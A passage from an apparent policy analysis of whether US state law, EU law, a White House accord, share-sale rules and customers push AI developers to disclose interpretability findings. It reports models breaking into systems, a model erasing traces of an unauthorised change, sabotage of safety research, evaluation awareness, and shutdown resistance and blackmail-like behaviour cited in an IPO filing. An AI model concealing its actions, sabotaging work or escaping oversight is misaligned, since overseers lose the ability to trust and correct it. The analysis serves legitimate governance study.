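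The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause became public over the following days. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). All of this evidence came from the model's answers, so finding it did not require access to the model's activations.

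It is doubtful that the finding justified the order. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

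The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter, which records Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity. Like the order, these promises mainly address what people might do with the model.

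The system card for the two models, available at the time, contained more worrying evidence about the model's own conduct. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, as Simula points out. That result was also behavioural, and no published account of the directive includes it. An official worried about foreign hackers would understandably put a jailbreak first, but the choice resembles the developers' own record of responding mainly to capabilities and incidents. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason.

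### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to put an independent board committee in charge of all these measures.

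One clause of the accord commits the signatories to ensuring that their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this wording to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that summer's incidents, and in August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a misconfigured security test.

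Interpretability might have had some indirect influence, since officials could have read Anthropic's white-box analysis of the Mythos 5 incident, published on 9 September, almost three weeks before the signing. But the break-ins had been public since July, and a clause against unauthorised access doesn't depend on the analysis's findings. Anthropic considered the white-box part inconclusive.

The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce a process for controls that monitor alignment in critical areas by that date. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the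 board committee review their compliance by then.

These dates are not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only sends prompts and reads the answers. Companies could use interpretability to fulfill the promise to monitor alignment. Monitoring sparse autoencoder features, as Anthropic did while training Mythos Preview, would satisfy it, but so would having a second model read transcripts.

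### Paying for research

Governments have been more willing to fund interpretability than to require it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The plan's main purpose is to speed up AI, and Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* summarises the plan's first aim as ensuring that government does not slow innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute gives grants for alignment research, including interpretability.

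A grant can make it cheaper to examine a model's internals, and perhaps to fix problems in the model. But no rule requires developers to use the research, and a developer that finds something alarming with it has no new duty to tell anyone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes going further without regulation. It recommends grants, prizes and tax credits, as well as agreements under which federal laboratories would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use to find weaknesses and interpretability researchers would help fix them. It also recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI for such uses, for instance by counting a buyer's ignorance of how a model works as part of the model's cost.

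Unlike grants to universities, that preference would give developers a commercial reason to invest. However, an agency would need to rank models by how well people understand them, which the memo concedes is currently hard. It suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could start work on the measurements, but acknowledges that even this may be premature.

### A test case for the rules

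Suppose a developer's researchers read the activations of a model doing ordinary work inside the company and find signs that it is hiding something from the people who oversee it. Must the company tell anyone if nothing has gone wrong and nobody outside has noticed?

What developers must disclose depends partly on what the model did. Mythos Preview's unspoken suspicion of tests involved no hostile act, but in one episode the model erased the traces of an unauthorised change.

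### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

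The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

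A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this information in an ordinary system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally.

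Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is deception, which a developer must report even if no harm follows. This rule applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques" against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, provided the behaviour occurred outside any test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

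Unspoken suspicion of a test would not meet this definition, which requires the model to use a deceptive technique. Representing the possibility of a test is not a technique. The case of the erased traces comes much closer, because the model acted during real work and against the company's ability to see what it had done. The transcript was ambiguous, so the reading of the model's activations was an important part of the evidence that it was covering up its actions rather than tidying. An interpretability finding could therefore make an ambiguous incident reportable.

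The developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Anthropic found clear cover-ups extremely rare, so it could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, though another company might reasonably report the same episode. Outsiders would not see how either company decided. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit whatever the company describes as a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The emergency office's first annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

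The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that never reads its models' activations will have fewer incidents of this kind to report.

The required risk assessments might instead reveal the sign of deception. The framework must cover the danger that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, so a disturbing reading should affect the confidential summary that goes to the emergency office. The public summary, which accompanies a release, covers only assessments that the company carried out under its own framework. If that framework includes white-box tests, their results belong in the assessment, but a company whose framework omits them can comply without having any white-box results to summarise. A company's promise to run such tests becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, although the company may remove it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30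 days.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had found signs of deception could hardly announce that its tests had found none. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it might also apply to the statement about the pace of research in Anthropic's August risk report, though a court would first have to decide whether that statement concerned catastrophic risk. A company therefore takes less legal risk by staying silent about a finding than by making a misleadingly reassuring statement about it.

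The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them, so they face no fine under that clause if they fail to report.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators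 then replaced much of the text with language from California's law, including its definition of the models covered.

The strictest duties again fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Davis Polk, they must publish and follow a risk framework, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. The terms Hochul announced in December 2025 give them 72 hours to report an incident and allow the state to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

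If New York's definition of an incident follows California's as closely as the rest of the text does, the test case has the same result in both states. New York gives companies less time to report, however. Three days is enough to report what a model did but rarely enough to establish what its activations meant. Anthropic took about six weeks after disclosing its July incidents to settle on a diagnosis. A company in doubt would either report weak evidence or decide that it had not yet found an incident.

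New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If white-box measurements become more reliable, that office might be able to ask for them without a new statute.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reaches more models than either state law and carries much larger fines. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine their developers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

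Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

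The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Signs that a model is deceptive don't qualify if no such harm results, even if the model has acted deceptively. The EU's incident-reporting rule is therefore narrower than California's.

The code of practice for general-purpose models fills part of this gap. The Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code was published. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before they release it, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Loss of control is one of the risks they must always assess. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined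 its justification for accepting the risk.

This comes closest to a duty to report the finding in the test case. If a signatory had argued that its model was safe because it showed no tendency to evade oversight, and its researchers then found that the model was concealing its actions, the company would have to revise the argument and send it to the AI Office. It would not necessarily have to tell the public, because signatories publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company whose safety argument rested entirely on the model's limited capabilities might conclude that the finding did not undermine that argument.

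The code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art but does not specifically require interpretability. That requirement could come to include white-box methods as they improve. For now, a developer can plausibly argue that these methods are too unreliable to count.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, in outline | Models above 10²⁵ operations |
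| Public documents | Risk framework; summary of risk assessments with each release | Risk framework | Training data summary; safety summaries only where needed |
| Confidential reports | Incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents; a report on each model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
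| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Internal sign of deception, no act | No incident report | Probably no incident report | Only if it undermines the safety case |
| Cover-up without harm | Only if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably the same | Only if it undermines the safety case |

Under the White House accord, a signatory's internal team should make sure someone deals with the problem, and the outside auditor may learn of it and report to the board committee. Nobody has to inform the government or the public.

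### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
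- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The embedded evaluators would change the test case most, because someone working inside the company could learn of a white-box finding without waiting for the company to classify it as an incident. An approval process would help only if the regulator asked about the model's internals or the application had to cover them. New liability for unintended actions would raise the expected cost of leaving a known fault unfixed, but it would not by itself make the company disclose the fault. Sponsors will have to reintroduce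 any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress sits in January 2027.

### Should the law require interpretability?

Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that governments should not require companies to use interpretability, at least not yet, because the practice was so undeveloped in April 2025 that nobody could tell what a law should require. But he wanted a law that made companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He wanted this so that companies could learn from each other and everyone could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

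Three months later his company, Anthropic, turned the second half of this into a proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, certify that they follow it, and release a system card with every model. It would also make lying about compliance illegal. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It added that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they were then making voluntarily.

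The technical evidence still supports Amodei's caution about a mandate. Natural language autoencoders produce made-up details, and probes that detect one kind of lie can miss another. If a law required a white-box test without naming a standard, a developer could choose the tool least likely to find a problem and publish the favorable result. If the law did name a standard, it could force companies to keep using an outdated method.

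However, the objection that nobody knows what to ask for has weakened. Anthropic has since published the share of transcripts in which a model's internal states, but not its output, showed suspicion that it was being tested, and developers run probes in their products. A legislator could at least ask whether a company took such measurements and what the results were, without prescribing a method.

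American lawmakers have not adopted even this modest request. California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors, and interpretability is not among them. Anthropic's own proposal did not mention it either. A developer with no interpretability research can comply fully with the law without disclosing that it has none. The comparison between companies that Amodei hoped for therefore still depends on what each company chooses to disclose.

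Naming the practice would also help with the problem Polinsky and Shavell raised, that a duty to publish findings can discourage companies from looking for them. A duty to disclose practices avoids much of this, because a company that had not looked would have to say so.

Anthropic has since supported stronger government powers. In its statement on the June directive, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It did not say whether those facts should include evidence from a model's internals.

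### Who writes the rules

California's law closely resembles Anthropic's proposal. It exempts smaller companies from the main duties, requires a published framework, accepts a system card as the report on each model and bans misleading claims. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote the rules. The legislature noted that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, and that some of them reported too little. It also set the revenue threshold at $500 million, whereas Anthropic had suggested something like $100 million, so the law covers fewer companies than Anthropic's example would have.

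A drawback of basing law on existing practice is that legislators start from options companies already tolerate, and each company still decides much of what its framework promises. Legislators can easily leave out a practice that companies never adopted, such as regularly reporting white-box results on a common scale, even if no one argues against it.

Companies had a more direct role in the federal review of new models. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. In August the administration presented the system to leading AI companies at the White House, but it did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release, and that the system covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities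 that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and that only a handful of companies attended.

Critics of the arrangement disagree about how strict the rules should be, but all object to the secrecy. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about regulation than about a lack of it, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

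The June directive partly answers the charge that companies get the rules they want, since the government shut off Anthropic's newest models over the company's objections, at least for a few weeks. But the episode also gave the large companies more influence over what comes next. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to turn into an attack. These are sensible measures of misuse by customers, but none of them would identify a model that was deceiving its developer.

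The companies will also set the standards under the accord. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and the minimum standards due on 31 January are internal. Each company will hire the auditor who checks those standards.

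## Do customers, investors and the public respond?

Customers, investors and voters could still put pressure on a developer where the law lets it decide what to do about a finding. There is little evidence that any of them has responded to an interpretability finding. Researchers at banks are interested in the methods. Investors gained a legal claim to accurate information from Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026, but they bought eagerly after reading its warnings. There is no direct evidence of how the general public has responded.

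### What customers ask for

Regulated companies are the most likely buyers of white-box evidence, because they may have to explain their decisions to a regulator. Dario Amodei has said that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He was describing demand for his own product, so his statement is weak evidence of what customers want.

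Work by people in finance is better evidence of interest. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, studied which words GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, attended to when they asked it to spot possible violations of fair-lending law. Ten months later Tatsat and Shater (2025), both quantitative analysts at Barclays, wrote in *Beyond the Black Box* that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first work of its kind in finance. This suggests that few people in the industry were following the subject. They used sparse autoencoders on Google's open model Gemma, and other techniques on GPT-2, to see whether a bank could find and adjust the features behind a credit assessment, a trading signal, a biased answer or an invented fact.

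The trade publication Risk.net published the paper as *Beyond the black box* (2026) in September. A month later it released a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, about the analysts' method for monitoring AI through its internals. This shows interest from inside a large bank, but it does not show that Barclays uses the method or asks its suppliers for anything similar. The 2025 paper gives the analysts' own views, and they described the approach as "not yet widely adopted".

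A bank also may not need a developer's help. If a supervisor insisted on white-box evidence, the bank could switch to an open-weight model, as Tatsat and Shater did for their tests, and do the analysis itself. Demand for interpretability could therefore grow a good deal without leading any developer of closed models to publish more.

Banks also have older ways to explain decisions. Tatsat and Shater list several for credit scoring, including decision trees and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among inputs such as income and existing debt. This weakens Amodei's argument that opacity keeps AI out of mortgage lending, since a lender can comply by using a simpler model for the decision itself. The questions banks have studied are mostly about bias and accuracy, so a developer could answer all of them well without knowing whether its model conceals things from its overseers.

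The most useful evidence would be a purchase contract that required white-box results, or an insurer that charged less because of them. No public example of either has emerged in this debate. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If so, insurers can't charge less for precautions against the worst outcomes, though they might for precautions against smaller losses. Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, and buyers of that size could ask for evidence privately.

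### What customers did after bad news

Sales are a crude test of whether customers punish a developer for disclosing faults. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July 2026 and its harsher diagnosis on 9 September, both in the third quarter. Its revenue rose about 47 per cent that quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, after more than doubling in the second quarter. One would expect such a slowdown if the disclosures had put off some customers.

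Other explanations fit the slowdown better. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 AI Models* attributes it to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames unpopular model versions, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and perhaps the season. He also thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out that summer's most serious known attack. Customers choosing on safety would have been unlikely to move to OpenAI. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month.

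One very large customer did leave over a developer's safety policy. In February, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on military use of its technology, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it might lose material revenue as a result. The dispute was about permitted uses, not model internals, but it shows that a powerful buyer can penalize a developer financially for caution.

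### How a share sale creates a duty to disclose

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the business, its finances and its main risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if the statement contains a material falsehood or is misleading because it omits a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

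The SEC's staff read drafts of the registration statement and may ask for more detail about the risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. The company must make the statement public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, and it can't sell any until the SEC declares the statement effective. After listing, it must report every quarter. Tim Law, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called this a "healthy thing" for AI companies in WTOP's *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026).

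Anthropic's public filing of 26 October devoted about 94 pages to risks. In an earlier draft, seen by Reuters, the company told investors that models might resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". It also called the possibility that a model knows it is being tested a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic had measured this evaluation awareness partly by reading activations, and was now warning investors about it, with legal consequences. The public filing adds that Anthropic may discover an ability only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", which is a commercial reason to worry about poorly understood models.

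These passages are warnings about what may happen, and investors can't use them to compare one model with another. A company can protect itself by warning about everything, which is close to Grossman's fear that sellers would bury important facts among trivial ones. Anthropic also did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, though it gave a partial figure elsewhere. In one sample week in July, safety received 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research.

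Critics disagree about what an honest filing would look like. The website The State of AI argues that if Anthropic described the danger as its staff do, it would give opposing lawyers a document conceding that its main product might be catastrophic, but if it wrote more mildly, the public statements of its researcher Evan Hubinger would contradict the filing. Mowshowitz thinks the company chose the milder course, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

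Materiality also limits what a company must disclose when it sells shares. Suppose a white-box finding raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. The expected loss is $10 million, less than 0.001 per cent of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so lawyers could reasonably leave the finding out. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the company might have to pay for it or lose business over it. For Google or Meta, which have been listed for years and earn most of their money from advertising, a fault in one model is even less likely to be material. OpenAI has put off its listing until next year.

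### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's successive filings are an example of the duty in practice, although the case involved no white-box evidence. Within eight days, the company changed its public position on the research-acceleration threshold in its safety policy.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | An amended S-1 warns that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold, but has not found that any current model has passed it |
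| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 with a system card that does not treat the threshold as met |
| 10 November | A further amendment announces that Anthropic has met the threshold, and sets a price range of $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices the shares at $83 |
| 19 November | The shares open at $111.50 and close at $97.17 |

UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* describes the first amendment, in which Anthropic also admitted that it had sometimes noticed an acceleration only afterwards. In the next version, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company relied on what it expected from future models.

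The timing suggests that the threat of lawsuits may have led to the admission, since the company was about to sell shares to people who could sue over a misleading omission. But between the two amendments, METR had published its estimate of the acceleration, which may have been enough to prompt the admission. The SEC's staff could also have asked for the change. National Law Review warns that companies often revise their filings for business reasons, so a change in the text doesn't show who wanted it.

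### How the market reacted

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the admission. The final IPO price was about 6 per cent above the top of the range. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day while the main American indexes fell by more than 2 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*.

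None of this measures the effect of the disclosure. The shares had no market price before 19 November, so there is no earlier price for comparison. Inflation figures, the midterm elections and a fall in technology stocks all affected the sale, and one analyst thought the banks had deliberately set the price range low. Investors may also have taken the threshold as good news. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On that reading, Anthropic's disclosure of dangerous acceleration was also a sign that its plan was working. A finding that a model deceives its developer would be a cleaner test, because investors would have no such reason to welcome it.

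For comparison, Mowshowitz estimates that bets on Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent when its disappointing third-quarter revenue became known. Traders were evidently paying attention to news about the company.

Now that the shares trade daily, researchers can run a standard event study. They would estimate how the shares usually move with the market, *R = a + bM*, where *R* is the return on the shares and *M* the return on the market. The unexplained part of the return on the day of a disclosure, *R − (a + bM)*, estimates the disclosure's effect. Small effects would be hard to detect. If the unexplained part typically varies by 4 per cent a day (an invented figure), a single disclosure would have to move the shares by about 8 per cent, or roughly $100 billion at the first day's closing price, to be distinguishable from ordinary daily variation.

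Unhappy shareholders would have limited influence. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the board. Shareholders can sell or sue, but they can't outvote the founders to demand more or less safety work. This arrangement lends some credibility to Amodei's promise on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He also promised to keep investing in interpretability. But the company had told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, and employees who hold shares also have reason to care about the price.

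### The public

No published survey or experiment seems to have isolated how people react to learning that developers don't understand their models, or that researchers found signs of concealment inside one. General polls about trust in AI can't isolate this reaction, because the answers may also reflect what respondents have heard about lost jobs, chatbots and break-ins.

A suitable experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four descriptions of the same model. One would be neutral, and another would add that the developer can't fully explain how the model works. The other two would say that the model hid an unauthorised change, which researchers discovered from its activations in one version and from its written reasoning in the other. Comparing responses to these two versions would separate the effect of white-box evidence from the effect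 of the misconduct. The study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for regulation from 50 to 55 per cent. People's answers may still not match whether they stop using the product.

News coverage is a weak substitute, and nobody appears to have counted it systematically. Most reports on Anthropic's prospectus focused on dramatic behaviour and outcomes, such as blackmail, resistance to shutdown and new bioweapons. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* did quote the warning that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", which comes close to the subject of interpretability. When Fable 5.2 came out, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* told general readers about the summer's break-ins and the fears they had raised. The detailed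 debate about what the model's ability to recognise tests meant took place largely on LessWrong. This difference is unsurprising, because incidents have victims and a story to report.

Organised groups respond more readily than individual readers. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Because the claim depends on what the companies knew, it could give them another reason not to look for faults.

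### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that frightening disclosures are advertisements, because calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published an essay in June 2026 urging an industry-wide pause. Tom's Hardware questioned whether the warning, which came a few weeks after the company had declared Mythos too powerful for general release, was bluster. Axios described Anthropic's new research institute as partly a way to extend its brand as the responsible lab.

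Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads the institute, told Axios that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story", which sometimes means the risks and sometimes the possible abundance. Axios considered the company's admission about self-improving AI real despite the branding. Inc. Russia acknowledged that alarming language in the share filing might partly serve marketing, but noted that Claude's abilities in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity had improved sharply that year. The warning could be both good publicity and true, and METR's outside estimate supports the claim of rapid progress.

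The share filing is only limited evidence against the charge that Anthropic's safety warnings are advertising. Securities law mainly punishes companies for sounding too optimistic, so an exaggerated warning carries little legal risk. Anthropic did tell investors that its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash", and its quarrel with the government makes that disclosure more than a formality. If the safety warnings are advertising, they have also damaged the company's political relations to an unusual degree.

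The charge of marketing is much stronger against warnings about capability than against most interpretability findings. Saying that a model can break into any major operating system will interest buyers as well as frighten them. It is harder to see what Anthropic gains commercially from reporting that a model covered something up, that a probe was noisy, or that a gap in its weapons filters went unnoticed for a long time. A reader who suspects marketing could check whether a developer also discloses dull and embarrassing failures like these.

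## What did disclosure change in other industries?

In other industries, disclosure has changed companies' conduct most clearly where government inspectors gave a simple grade that customers saw before buying. The effect is harder to judge where companies estimated their own figures. Many organisations have ignored a legal duty to report when nobody enforced it. For disclosure of interpretability findings to change AI developers' conduct, outsiders would need a measure they were able to compare between companies, check and act on, and companies that stayed silent would need to face a penalty.

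### Exxon's climate projections

Scientists at the oil company Exxon began reporting projections of global warming in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves. They compared all 16 with the temperatures observed up to 2019.

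Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) were accurate if each emissions scenario is counted separately, or 10 of 12 (83 per cent) if each graph or table is counted once. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in projections by academic and government scientists. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat their comparison of the projections with the temperature record.

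Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, so Exxon's scientists were sharing their findings with other scientists while its executives told the public something different. An AI developer could likewise publish sound interpretability research and give its customers a more reassuring account of its products. A duty to publish research would not prevent this, but a ban on misleading statements, such as California's, might.

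University scientists could build climate models without Exxon's help, and temperature measurements eventually showed who was right. Outsiders can't record a closed AI model's activations, and they may never be able to check what its developer found. The developer could therefore hide a finding for longer than Exxon could have hidden global warming.

### Meta's research on young users

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, an employee, had copied. In one study, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook, now Meta, said the newspaper had misrepresented its research.

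In 2025, current and former Meta employees told the US Congress that after the leak, the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, the leak informed the public once but made Meta less willing to study harms, much as the theory of disclosure predicts for a company that expects its findings to be used against it. But this is disputed testimony about one company, and no published count compares Meta's research before and after the leak.

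An AI developer would lose more by stopping its interpretability research, because the researchers also do commercially useful work, such as helping to find faulty training data and building filters that need little compute. But the developer could still steer them away from questions with awkward answers, such as whether a model deceives its overseers.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

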